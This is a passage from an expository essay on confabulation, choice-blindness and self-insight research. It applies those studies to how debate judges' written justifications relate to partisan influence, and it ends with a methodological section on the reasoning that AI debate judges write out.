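This evidence is observational, so it needs more caution than the experiments do. A judge who grants an appeal has more reason to call someone credible, so the decisions could explain some of the difference in wording unless the comparison is between appeals with the same outcome. The pattern also describes hundreds of judgments together. If ethnicity changes the outcome in 3 to 5 appeals out of 100, most judgments in favour of a member of the judge's own group would have come out the same way anyway,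 and a reader cannot use a warm word about a witness to identify the few in which ethnicity made the difference.

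## Experiments that swapped people's choices

A group at Lund University in Sweden devised an experiment that, unlike the Kenyan study, shows when a particular person's explanation is wrong. The researchers ask people to choose between two options, secretly present the rejected option as the chosen one, and ask people why they chose it. They use the term "choice blindness" for a failure to notice the swap.

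### Choosing one face and explaining another

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. For 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

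People noticed 13 percent of the swaps at once, and 26 percent counting those they mentioned only later. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, and some of their reasons fitted only the face they had rejected. For example, one person who had picked the dark-haired woman explained the choice by saying they loved blondes.

### Searching the wording for signs of invention

In the 2005 study, raters who did not know which answers followed a swap found no difference between those answers and the others in how emotional, specific or certain they were, although one might expect reasons invented on the spot to be hesitant, hedged or vague. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then searched a new set of answers with two kinds of text analysis.

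They ran the face experiment with another 80 people, who noticed 27.5 percent of the swaps. After removing the noticed swaps and some unusable recordings, they had 228 answers about real choices and 163 about swapped ones. The short answers averaged 20 words, and the long ones averaged 97 because the experimenter spent up to a minute nodding and asking for more.

The first method was word-frequency analysis. For each answer, the researchers counted words of a certain type and divided by the total number of words. These are some of the average rates per 100 words in the long answers:

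| | Real choice | Swapped choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" and "I think" | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Filled pauses, such as "um" | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| First-person pronouns | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nouns | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Positive adjectives | 4.7 | 3.7 |

Only the differences in nouns and positive adjectives were statistically significant. Both make sense, since people might say less about a face they had rejected and praise it less. But neither difference was significant in the short answers or in the answers from 2005. The published results include 47 comparisons for the new answers, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three would be significant by chance even if the swap had no effect on wording. Men's and women's answers differed significantly on more than 20 measures, so the method could detect large enough differences.

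The second method, latent semantic analysis, compares meanings. It gives each word a position in a space where words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. The researchers built their space from a million words of Swedish text. They recorded in a table which words appeared within 15 words of each other, then used singular value decomposition to compress the table into 150 dimensions. Each answer's position was the average of its words' positions.

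They then measured the distance between the average position of the real-choice answers and that of the swapped-choice answers. They also shuffled all the answers into two random groups 200 times and measured the distance each time, to see what distance chance would produce. If the true grouping gives about the same distance as the random ones, the two kinds of answer do not differ in meaning by this measure. With this method they could distinguish men's answers from women's, but the answers about real and swapped choices were again very similar.

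Johansson and colleagues admit that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. For hedges in the long answers, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about a fifth or more. Averaging the positions of words also ignores their order, so "she looks kind, not cold" and "she looks cold, not kind" get the same average. A current language model could analyze the answers much more closely and might find a difference.

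Still, these results give coders little reason to expect that they can spot confabulation from the text alone. Detail and confidence were about as common after a swap as after a real choice, so they are poor evidence that a reason is accurate. Even a weak signal would not help much. According to Johansson and colleagues, software that detects lies from wording is right only about 60 to 65 percent of the time. Suppose software could detect confabulation with 65 percent accuracy, and that of the 80 judges who ruled for A with their own party behind it, the 25 whose verdicts depended on party all confabulated and the other 55 gave accurate reasons. The software would flag about 16 of the 25 and 19 of the 55, so more than half of the judges it flagged would have given accurate reasons.

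In a commentary on the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard took the similarity to imply that people may explain real choices by the same process as swapped ones. That is possible, but different processes can produce similar explanations. The Lund group was more cautious in its reply, claiming only that people sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. It treated confabulation about real choices as a hypothesis still to test.

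### Explanations that fit the original choice

Coders can learn more from an explanation if they know what the person originally chose. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013), 98 people built imaginary pension portfolios of three to six funds. In two of the five rounds, the researchers replaced one fund with another, showed the portfolio on a screen and asked people to explain each choice. People noticed 28.5 to 37.2 percent of the swaps. The experiment ended for anyone who noticed the first swap, and the higher figure assumes that they would also have noticed the second.

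Three raters then sorted 115 explanations from people who had not noticed a swap. They judged that 62 percent described the original choice and that 20 percent contained something that contradicted it. The other 18 percent were too general, irrelevant or missing. One person who had picked low-risk American and European bonds praised Asia's economic boom after the researchers substituted an Asian fund. Another, shown a biotech fund instead of their own choice, described it as very safe and based on European government bonds, which fit the fund they had picked.

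Most of these people seem to have remembered their reasons and attached them to the wrong fund. This is a useful corrective to the face studies, though 62 percent is probably too high, because the raters gave the speaker the benefit of the doubt when a detail could have fitted either fund, and in one of the two rounds the replacement was deliberately similar. The raters agreed on only 71 percent of the explanations, with a kappa of 0.52.

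The difference from the face studies may also come from what people could see while explaining their choices. The pension researchers took away the descriptions of the funds before asking for explanations, so people had to rely on memory. In the face studies, people were holding a photograph with many new details they could cite. A debate judge who writes a justification with the transcript on the screen is much like the people in the face studies, because the transcript contains reasons for both verdicts.

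### Political answers moved across the scale

Moore and Haggard had two other objections. The first was that participants might have noticed the swap but not wanted to tell the experimenter. The Lund group replied that many participants were astonished to learn of the trick. Of those who had reported no swaps, 84 percent said they would have noticed one. The second objection was that few people care deeply about a stranger's face, so Moore and Haggard suggested testing moral decisions instead.

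Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people rate statements on a questionnaire, then secretly reversed two of the statements. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, report that 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. People missed 31 percent of the reversals even for statements they had rated at either end of the scale. Hall and colleagues (2013) extended the method to political attitudes. In both studies, people accepted more than half of the altered answers as their own. The researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they could not see whether it had a lasting effect.

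In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, with 140 people and then with 232. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 policies from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), including a proposal that the Swedish state take over elementary schools from local authorities. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter went through four answers with them, including those two. Half of the participants only read out each statement and their supposed position, while the other half also had to explain why they held it. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. The researchers waited a week before telling participants that some of their answers had been altered.

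People corrected 48 percent of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second. They were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident about it, and in the second experiment those who did well on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more. Self-reported political involvement made no detectable difference.

When people accepted an altered answer, their own attitude moved towards it. The two experiments together give these estimates of the average shift, in points on the 100-point scale:

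| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only read out the altered answer | 20 | 10 |
| Also explained it | 30 | 20 |

A week later, between 41 and 47 percent of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from where the person had started. Of the answers that the tablet had not changed, 12 to 17 percent were on the opposite side.

The table leaves out the answers people corrected, which makes the effect of explaining harder to judge. People who had to explain corrected about 55 percent of the altered answers, compared with about 45 percent for the others. Explaining may have helped people with firm views notice the change, so that those who still accepted it were already easier to move. This could account for some of the gap but probably not all of it. Suppose people only read out 100 altered answers and accepted 55, with an average shift of 20 points. If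 10 of those 55 had not shifted at all, removing them would raise the average to about 24, still well short of the 30 for people who explained. When Strandberg and colleagues compared all the altered answers, whether or not people accepted them, explaining had no statistically significant effect in either experiment.

Writing a justification may therefore change what some judges think. The risk seems greatest when a judge barely holds the position. Explaining made no detectable difference to answers that the tablet had not changed, so a judge who is already sure of a verdict may be little affected. But if Dale had ruled for A with a confidence of only 52, writing three sentences against the minimum wage might have made him more strongly opposed to it, and he would have taken that view into his next debate on wages. Researchers should record the verdict and the confidence rating before asking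 for reasons, and avoid giving one judge several debates on the same issue. They should also make sure that the screen displays the right verdict, because a judge who sees the wrong one may defend it and come to believe it.

### An interview that never asks why

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, argued that people can describe how they made a choice if someone helps them to recall it. They repeated the face experiment with 30 participants. After most of the swaps, the researchers handed over the photograph and asked for reasons as usual, and participants noticed 33 percent of these swaps. Most participants also had one long interview about a swapped choice, with the photograph face down. They noticed 80 percent of these swaps, either when they turned the photograph over or in the questioning afterwards.

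The interview took 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer first asked people to return to the moment when they saw the two faces, then asked questions such as "What happens after this?" and "How do you go about looking at it?" Whenever someone began to justify the choice or talk in generalities, the interviewer led them back to that moment. People described things usually missing from a list of reasons, such as laying one face over the other in their minds like a sheet of tracing paper.

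The 80 percent comes from only 25 interviews and includes some people who identified the swapped photograph only after learning of the trick. With the interview, people noticed 32 percent of swaps as soon as they saw the photograph, compared with 10 percent without it. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues say that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces, and that it would make no sense to stop an interviewer from trying to help people remember.

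The interview clearly improved people's memory of which face they had chosen. Petitmengin and colleagues infer that people's descriptions of how they chose were reliable too, but the improved memory doesn't by itself establish this. Dale could remember every speech in the debate and the moment he settled on A without knowing that the sponsors' party had made him doubt B's study.

The method may still be worth using for a small sample of verdicts. A researcher could hide the transcript and ask the judge, "Go back to when you finished B's speech about rent. What happened next?" Half-hour interviews about 900 verdicts would take 450 hours.

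### A mistaken choice or a changed one

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett question whether people in these experiments are wrong about their choices. They describe two interpretations of someone who picks the first face and then defends the second. Under "choice error", the person falsely believes they prefer the second face. Under "choice change", the person now does prefer the second face and has only failed to notice that they changed their mind and why.

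The two philosophers favour choice change for at least some of the experiments, especially those about morality and politics. They think we should believe what people say they prefer unless there is good reason not to. They also note that people tend to stick with the new preference. When participants in a face study later chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended, and the shift in political attitudes in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments was still present a week later. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that preferences can also change after the opposite mistake. People who got the outcome they wanted through a wrong action confidently rejected that outcome, and this affected their later preferences.

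The political results suggest that both interpretations are partly right. Many people moved to the other side of the scale, but on average they did not move all the way to the altered answer. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people combined their memory of the original answer with the false record, which is reasonable if they trusted the record.

Choice change makes people's explanations look better. "I like her smile" can truly describe what someone likes now, but "I chose her because she smiled" is false on either interpretation, because they did not choose her. A coder who wants to know what drove a verdict needs the second kind of statement to be true, so choice change does little to make stated reasons more useful for that purpose.

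### Explaining a verdict that really happened

Dale did rule for A, whereas someone holding the wrong photograph never chose it. As Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett note, a person who confabulates about a real choice knows what they chose and is wrong only about what led to it. Dale may remember some of the causes of his verdict. A choice that never happened had no causes, so every reason people give for having made it is false, and the only accurate reply is that they didn't make it.

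The share of people who explain a swapped choice therefore can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong about why they made their real choices. A population that always explains its real choices accurately and one that never does could both miss 74 percent of the swaps in a face experiment and talk just as fluently about the wrong photographs. The experiments show that people can give a convincing reason without remembering any cause, but they don't measure how often people do this when they have a real cause to remember.

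A debate verdict would also be harder to swap without the judge noticing than a face. Dale spent much longer on his verdict than the few seconds people spent on each pair of faces, and he probably already had a view on the minimum wage. But people accepted reversals of firm political opinions, so some judges would probably miss a swapped verdict too.

A researcher could try the swap on debate judges by telling some who ruled for A that they had ruled for B, and asking them why. Coders would then compare their justifications with those of judges who really had ruled for B. If the coders could not tell the two groups apart, a judge's mention of B's point about rent would be only weak evidence that the point influenced the verdict, because judges who had rejected B's case could cite it just as convincingly.

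## Checking stated reasons against influence measured from verdicts

If researchers can't tell from the wording of a reason whether it is accurate, they need something outside the text to compare it with, such as the judge's record of verdicts. When a judge has ruled on many debates, a regression can estimate how much each factor influenced the verdicts. Researchers can then ask the judge how much each factor mattered and compare the answers with the estimates.

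### Fitting weights to one judge's verdicts

Suppose that Dale judges 100 debates on different state policies. Before each one, a coin toss decides whether he reads that Republicans back A and Democrats back B, or the reverse. Other people, half from each party, have already read the transcripts without party labels and rated each debater's case from 1 to 7. The average rating for A minus the average rating for B is the strength of A's case. The researcher fits this equation to Dale's verdicts:

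log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × party + c × strength

P is the probability that Dale rules for A. Party is 1 when Republicans back A and −1 when Democrats do. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps P between 0 and 1 whatever the right-hand side adds up to. The number a allows for a general lean towards whichever debater is called A, while b and c are the weights on party and on argument strength. Say the best fit is a = 0, b = 0.6 and c = 0.8. Dale's chance of ruling for A is then:

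| Strength of A's case | Republicans back A | Democrats back A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (evenly matched) | 65% | 35% |
| 1 | 80% | 55% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% |

When A's case is one point stronger, the percentages are 80 and 55, the same as for the 200 imaginary judges, so D is again 0.25. Party matters most when the arguments are about equally strong and much less when one side is clearly better.

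To compare these weights with what Dale says, the researcher can convert them to shares. If strength ran from −3 to 3 over the 100 debates, moving from the lowest to the highest adds 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 to the log odds, while switching the parties adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Party's share is 1.2 / (1.2 + 4.8), or 20 percent. If Dale gives party 10 out of 100 points and the arguments the other 90, he has understated party's influence by half.

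This share depends on the debates as well as on Dale. If strength had ranged only from −1 to 1, the same weights would give party 43 percent. So taking any one judge's points literally is less safe than checking whether judges who give party more points are also more influenced by it.

Errors in the strength ratings make the weight on strength too small, so Dale could look less responsive to arguments than he is, even if he describes himself accurately. The errors hardly bias the party weight, because a coin toss set the labels.

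### Why nine debates are too few

Judges in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues completed an average of 8.8 debates each. If those debates had carried random party labels, a judge whom party never influenced would still side with their own party in at least seven out of nine debates 9 percent of the time, the same chance as a fair coin landing heads at least seven times in nine tosses. Among 51 such judges, four or five would appear partisan by chance.

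For a judge whose true D is 0.25, nine debates give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.30. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly −0.34 to 0.84, which includes both judges who react against the party and judges who nearly always follow it. A researcher would need about 100 debates to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect in that judge. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took 11 minutes on average, so 100 debates would take more than 18 hours, and few people would read carefully for that long.

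Carro and colleagues gave each judge only one debate, partly so that one debate could not affect the judgment of the next. Liu and colleagues did the same. This design is good for measuring effects on groups, but it provides too little data to fit a model of an individual judge.

Pooling data across judges helps somewhat. Rahman and colleagues fitted regressions with a separate baseline for each judge, though they were predicting correct answers and had no party labels to include. A researcher could also give each judge a separate party weight, estimated partly from that judge's verdicts and partly from everyone else's. If the true values of D varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.15, an estimate based on nine debates should rest about 20 percent on the judge's own record and the remainder on the group average. With 100 debates, the judge's own record would count for nearly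 three quarters.

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used this kind of pooling to fit weights from only 14 choices per person. In the study, 239 people chose repeatedly among three houses described by six features, such as size and commuting time, and said how much weight they had given each feature. They repeated the task with new houses a day or two later. The fitted weights from the two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.47, compared with 0.76 for the stated weights. Some of the instability in the fitted weights came from inconsistent choices and some from measurement error.

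The researchers also used the weights from one session to predict choices in the other. Weights fitted to people's choices predicted about 83 percent correctly, and the weights people stated predicted about 81 percent, compared with a third for guessing. If a judge's stated and fitted weights differ after a handful of debates, the fitted ones may well be less accurate.

### Early research on self-insight

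Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared the weights people say they give to different cues with the weights a regression estimates from their judgments. In a typical study, people rated more than 100 cases that differed on several cues. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed this work in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* and noted that people repeatedly overstated how much they used minor cues and understated how much they relied on a few important ones. If debate judges make the same mistake and party is one of their main cues, they will understate its influence even if they are trying to be honest.

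Stating a weight as a number is an odd task, however, and people may know more about their judgments than they can express that way. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people were better at recognizing their own weights among other people's than at stating them. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test, in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had derived statistically from their prescribing.

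Debate researchers could borrow the recognition test. After judging many debates, Dale would read five short profiles, such as "follows the stronger argument unless the debate is close, then tends to side with his party", and choose the one that fits him best. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. A judge might accept such a description more readily than volunteer it, though one who dislikes the idea of being partisan could still pick a more flattering profile.

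Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one from statistics and one from the person's description, so a mismatch can come from either one failing. Many early studies assumed that everyone weighs all the cues and adds them up. Someone who looked only at the most important cue, and said so, could get a poor score for self-insight because the researchers had fitted the wrong model.

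### Choosing homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, set out to fix this problem. Across five studies with 1,144 people, they found much better self-knowledge than most earlier research had. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films whose trailers they might have to watch. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, people said how much they had cared about each feature and whether they had used certain shortcuts.

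The shortcuts were to decide on one feature alone, to treat every feature that mattered as equally important, and to note only which option was better on each feature, not by how much. The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices, covering the possible combinations of shortcuts and full weighing of every feature. Full weighing best described only 40 percent of people. They then averaged the weights from the six models, giving more influence to models that better explained the person's choices. They tested the method on simulated people with known weights, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly. The simulations also showed that so many choices were necessary.

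Each person's accuracy score was the correlation, across the nine features, between the fitted weights and the stated ones. To find out whether an outsider could do as well, the researchers ran two more studies in which each participant observed all 100 choices made by one earlier participant and then reported that person's weights. These observers earned more money for more accurate reports, while the people who had made the choices had no such incentive. Separately, the researchers described the first home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average score. These were the averages:

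| | People who chose | Observers | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same 100 choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | Not tested | 0.44 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 | Not asked |

Only three of the experts predicted a correlation of 0.80, and none predicted a higher one. Senior academics had the lowest average prediction, at 0.32. The experts' predictions about shortcuts were more accurate. They expected 36 percent of people to report all three correctly, and 35 to 36 percent did so for homes and 47 percent for films. Guessing would have been right about 17 percent of the time.

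The comparison with observers matters most for the old dispute about introspection. People's reports were more accurate than the guesses of outsiders, even though the outsiders had seen every choice, so the reports met Nisbett and Wilson's test. Morris and colleagues admit that people might have relied on theories about themselves, such as "I'd hate a small home", instead of observing their own thinking. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

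Some aspects of the studies made high scores easier to get. About half of the people in the home studies used only one feature, and they could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. Without these people, the averages fell slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the participants in the three choice studies, for reasons such as inattention or misunderstanding the questions. Individual scores ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate, so judges' confidence in their self-knowledge is probably a poor guide to which judges' reasons to believe.

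### When an influence is embarrassing

People rarely mind admitting that they chose a home for its kitchen, but Morris and colleagues warn that in social choices people may be motivated not to notice their biases, or may not want to reveal them. A high correlation between stated and fitted weights can also hide a serious omission. For example, a judge might have fitted weights on nine influences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and three zeros, with party as the 0.5. If the judge reports the other eight perfectly but puts party at zero, the correlation is still 0.88, higher than the average in any of the studies, even though the judge has denied the third-largest influence.

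For party, comparing judges with one another on that single influence is more useful. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, made this kind of comparison for the features of schools, with less encouraging results. In four experiments, about 1,600 people each made about 14 choices among three imaginary high schools, then stated how much weight they had given each feature. For each feature, the researchers tested whether people who claimed to give it more weight had done so. The average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, depending on the experiment and how people stated their weights. Parents of teenagers did no better than other people. In 16 to 21 percent of the choices, people's stated weights pointed to a different school than the weights fitted to their choices did.

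Even perfect self-knowledge would not have given a correlation of 1, since 14 choices reveal a person's weights only roughly. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as their stated weights implied. In the first three experiments, the simulated people's correlations averaged 0.77 to 0.79, well above those of the real participants. In their later paper on homes, jobs, colleges and dating, which used a different statistical method, people averaged about 0.5 and simulated people about 0.6, a smaller gap that was clear only for homes. But in all four areas, stated and fitted weights implied different choices more often for real people than for simulated ones.

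One of the seven school features was the percentage of students from racial and ethnic minorities, which many people would be reluctant to admit had influenced them. The average correlation was 0.52 to 0.54 in the first two experiments, which included this feature, and 0.48 in the third, which replaced it and three others. In the fourth, some groups saw the feature and others did not, and every group's average was between 0.45 and 0.50. These averages are only weak evidence that embarrassment did little harm. If people had known nothing about how they used this feature, the average over seven would have fallen by only about 0.08, which chance or other differences between the groups could easily hide.

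The fourth experiment offers a closer parallel to a party cue, because most participants also saw an overall grade for each school from an invented ratings website. Like a party's endorsement, the grade let people rely on someone else's verdict. Its fitted weight averaged between 12 and 17 percent, while people's own estimates of its weight averaged between 6 and 12 percent. Consulting a ratings website is not shameful, so people may underreport the influence of endorsements even when they aren't embarrassed by it. Part of the gap may be an artefact, though, because the fitted weight depends on the difference between a feature's best and worst levels, and random error tends to make small differences look bigger.

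This, along with the fact that Cohen's students barely noticed an influence that reversed their preferences, makes it risky to extend Morris and colleagues' result to party loyalty. That result gives some reason to believe a judge who says the evidence on hours mattered more than the evidence on rent, but much less reason to believe one who says party didn't matter at all.

A researcher could test this by adding a sensitive feature to the task with homes, such as the share of neighbours who vote for the other party. People would make their 100 choices and state their weights, and paid observers, who have no reason to protect the choosers' reputations, would again estimate the weights from the choices. If choosers were more accurate than observers about kitchens and traffic but less accurate about the neighbours' politics, embarrassment or an unwillingness to see oneself as partisan would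 be a likely explanation. Repeating the test with anonymous answers would help distinguish between these two explanations.

### A debate study that swaps the parties

A study of debate judges can combine both kinds of evidence, randomizing the party cue and collecting reasons from the same people. It could run like this with 1,200 judges, half from each party:

1. Researchers choose two policies that Republicans have sponsored in some states and Democrats in others, so that either label can be truthful. They prepare one debate transcript for each.
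2. In the first debate, every judge reads that their own party backs A. Each gives a verdict and a confidence rating, then writes a justification.
3. In the second debate, a random half of the judges read that their own party backs A, and the other half read that the other party does. They again give a verdict, a confidence rating and a justification.
4. Coders who don't know the judges' parties, verdicts or labels code all the justifications.

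The second debate measures D for the whole group. With 600 judges in each half, an estimate of 0.25 would have a margin of error of about 0.05. Researchers can also compare D between Republicans and Democrats, or between people who care a lot about the policy and people who don't, because they can sort judges into these groups before assigning the labels.

Sorting judges by the reasons they give in the second debate is harder, because the label can affect the reasons too. Suppose 100 judges' own party backed A, and 80 of them ruled for A. As before, about 25 of the 80 would have ruled for B after a swap, assuming that nobody reacts against their own party. If 6 of the 80 mention an identity consideration, all 6 might be among the 25, or none might be. So among the 74 who don't mention identity, between 19 and 25 verdicts depended on party, which is 26 to 34 percent. Without further assumptions,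 the share among the 6 who do mention it could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

The first debate is meant to fill this gap. In it, every judge's own party backed A, and the judges wrote their justifications before the second set of labels existed. Researchers can therefore sort judges by those justifications and compare D between the groups in the second debate. Suppose 120 of the 1,200 judges mention identity in the first debate, and their D in the second debate is 0.40, compared with 0.23 for the rest. Judges who mention identity would then be more partisan on average, but even with 1,200 judges, the gap would be only about twice its standard error.

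This comparison is about kinds of judges, and a highly partisan judge can still decide a particular debate on the arguments. To learn what drove one verdict, a researcher would have to see the same judge, at the same moment, rule on the same debate with the labels reversed. Showing the judge the reversed version afterwards doesn't work, because the judge will remember the arguments and may want to be consistent. After a year, the judge may have forgotten the arguments but may also have changed their mind about the debate topic, such as the minimum wage.

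Dale's 100 verdicts also give only a probability that party decided any one of them. When A's case is one point stronger, his weights give the same 80 and 55 percent chances of a verdict for A as the imaginary judges' verdicts. So when Republicans back A in such a debate and Dale decides for A, the chance that party decided his verdict is again at least 31 percent. This figure is better informed than one based on other Republicans.

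The same study could check substantive reasons by having a random half of the judges read a version of the debate without the figures on restaurant hours. The difference in verdicts between the two halves would show how much those figures mattered, and researchers could compare it with the share of judges who cite them. If 60 percent cite the figures but removing them changes only 10 percent of verdicts, many of those judges are probably justifying a verdict that didn't depend on the figures. Some may also have had enough other reasons to reach the same verdict.

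### What a mention of identity is worth

Suppose that identity drives 30 percent of verdicts. Judges mention an identity consideration in 10 percent of the justifications for those verdicts and in 4 percent of the rest. (All of these rates are invented.) Of 1,000 verdicts, 300 are identity-driven and 30 of those come with a mention. Of the other 700, 28 come with one. So there are 58 mentions, and the chance that a verdict with a mention was identity-driven is

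30 / (30 + 28) = 52 percent

Among the 942 verdicts without a mention, 270 (29 percent) were identity-driven. Finding a mention raises the probability that a verdict was identity-driven from 30 percent to about even, but 94 percent of the justifications contain no mention, and for those the probability barely changes.

Other rates would make the codes more informative, or less. Here identity still drives 30 percent of verdicts:

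| Mentioned when identity drove the verdict | Mentioned when it did not | Chance after a mention | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 52% | 29% |
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |
| 40% | 4% | 81% | 21% |
| 80% | 4% | 90% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 4% | 10% | 15% | 31% |

When a judge mentions identity, that is strong evidence that identity influenced the verdict if judges rarely mention it otherwise, even if most identity-driven judges don't mention it. Silence is strong evidence against that influence only if most identity-driven judges do mention it. For silence to lower the probability of influence from 30 to 15 percent, about 60 percent of them would have to mention identity, and nothing in the research on party cues suggests that so many would.

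The pattern in the last row of the table could occur if partisan judges hid their motives while scrupulous ones wrote things like "I'm a Democrat, so I tried extra hard to be fair to A". A mention of identity would then make it less likely that identity drove the verdict. This is one reason to code what a judge says about identity as well as whether the judge mentions it.

Coding errors weaken the evidence further by bringing the two rates closer together. If a model finds 80 percent of real mentions and wrongly marks 5 percent of other texts, true rates of 10 and 4 percent would appear as 12.5 and 8 percent. A marked justification would then raise the probability only to 40 percent.

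Counting mentions is also an inefficient way to compare groups of verdicts. Suppose that identity drives 30 percent of verdicts in one debate format and 50 percent in another. At the original rates, the share of justifications with a mention would rise only from 5.8 to 7 percent. Researchers would need about 6,500 justifications from each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they randomized the party labels and compared D between the formats, about 650 verdicts in total would be enough.

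A judge's coded reason can be combined with evidence from that judge's verdicts or group. Dale and Ellen both ruled for A, which their own party backed, so each starts with at least a 31 percent probability that party decided the verdict. If we start from 31 percent and use the original rates of mention, Dale's line about the Democrats raises his probability to 53 percent. Ellen wrote only about restaurant hours, which lowers hers to 30 percent, even though her party did decide her verdict.

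## The written reasons of AI judges

Researchers can have a language model judge a debate again with the parties swapped and no memory of the first round, which they can't do with a human judge. Many debates already have AI judges, which write out their reasoning on request. A coder could apply the same codebook to these texts as to human justifications, but language models and people produce them through different processes.

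### Reasoning first, repeated and edited

Dale wrote his justification after deciding. Rahman and colleagues told their AI judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, as did Carro and colleagues. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so its written reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

An explanation that comes before the verdict may still have had no effect on it, though. Carro and colleagues' judges picked an answer before they read the debate, and the final prompt repeated that answer before asking for their reasoning, so they could have been defending it. Some models also reason in text that the user never sees. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven language models as judges, two of which can't run without such hidden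 reasoning. A model may then have settled on its verdict before writing the explanation that a researcher reads, even if the explanation is printed first.

A researcher can also give an AI judge the same debate 100 times. If it rules for A in 80 runs when Republicans back A and in 55 when Democrats do, D is 0.25 for that judge on that debate. Human judges can only provide such a figure as a group. (An AI judge has no party of its own unless the prompt assigns one, so coders should record which party it mentions.)

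A hundred runs also produce a hundred justifications, but these contain much less information than justifications from a hundred people. If all 100 cite restaurant hours, that is closer to one opinion than to 100. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly sampled verdicts from the same judge and found that its errors were highly correlated, at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

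Finally, a researcher can edit the reasoning. They can stop the judge after its first sentence and ask for the verdict. If the verdict is the same as with the full text, the rest of the text probably made no difference. They can also change "restaurants cut hours" to "restaurants kept the same hours" and let the judge continue from there. If it now rules for B, the sentence helped drive the verdict. If it still rules for A, it may have had enough other reasons, or it may have reread the transcript and ignored the edit.

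Even a successful edit doesn't show why the judge wrote the sentence. Cohen's students described a welfare programme as harsh because of who opposed it, and a party label could similarly lead a model to accept A's figures. The label would then have produced the sentence about restaurants, which in turn drove the verdict.

### Judges with an assigned identity

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants. The prompt first lists the persona's age, gender, type of place where they grew up, political stance, income, ethnicity, language, education and religion. It then lists the participant's yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, such as whether the virus was man-made.

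After that, the prompt tells the judge to keep an "analytical and objective tone" and to challenge claims that lack a cited source. Before the verdict, the judge must work through eight steps covering the arguments, the evidence, the sources and the answers to its questions. None of the steps covers how the judge's politics or background might matter. A model that follows them will write almost only about substantive considerations, whatever drove its verdict. If a coder found few identity considerations in these texts, that would mostly reflect the prompt.

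Carro and colleagues gave the judge a prior belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed, and told it to respond authentically from that perspective. It was to rely only on this belief and the debate, not on its general knowledge, but could change its mind if the debate provided strong enough reasons. Across three small open models, the judge's first answer matched the assigned belief about 76 percent of the time. Some versions of the prompt added a demographic profile, which made little difference (about 78 percent).

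A model given Dale's profile writes what a person like Dale would plausibly write, based on its training text. It has not lived in Dale's town or voted in its elections, so it resembles the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who never saw the job applicant's file but reported how such facts would influence them. The model may guess correctly, but its stated reasons are evidence of how it plays a Republican, and a researcher would still need to study real Republicans to learn how they decide.

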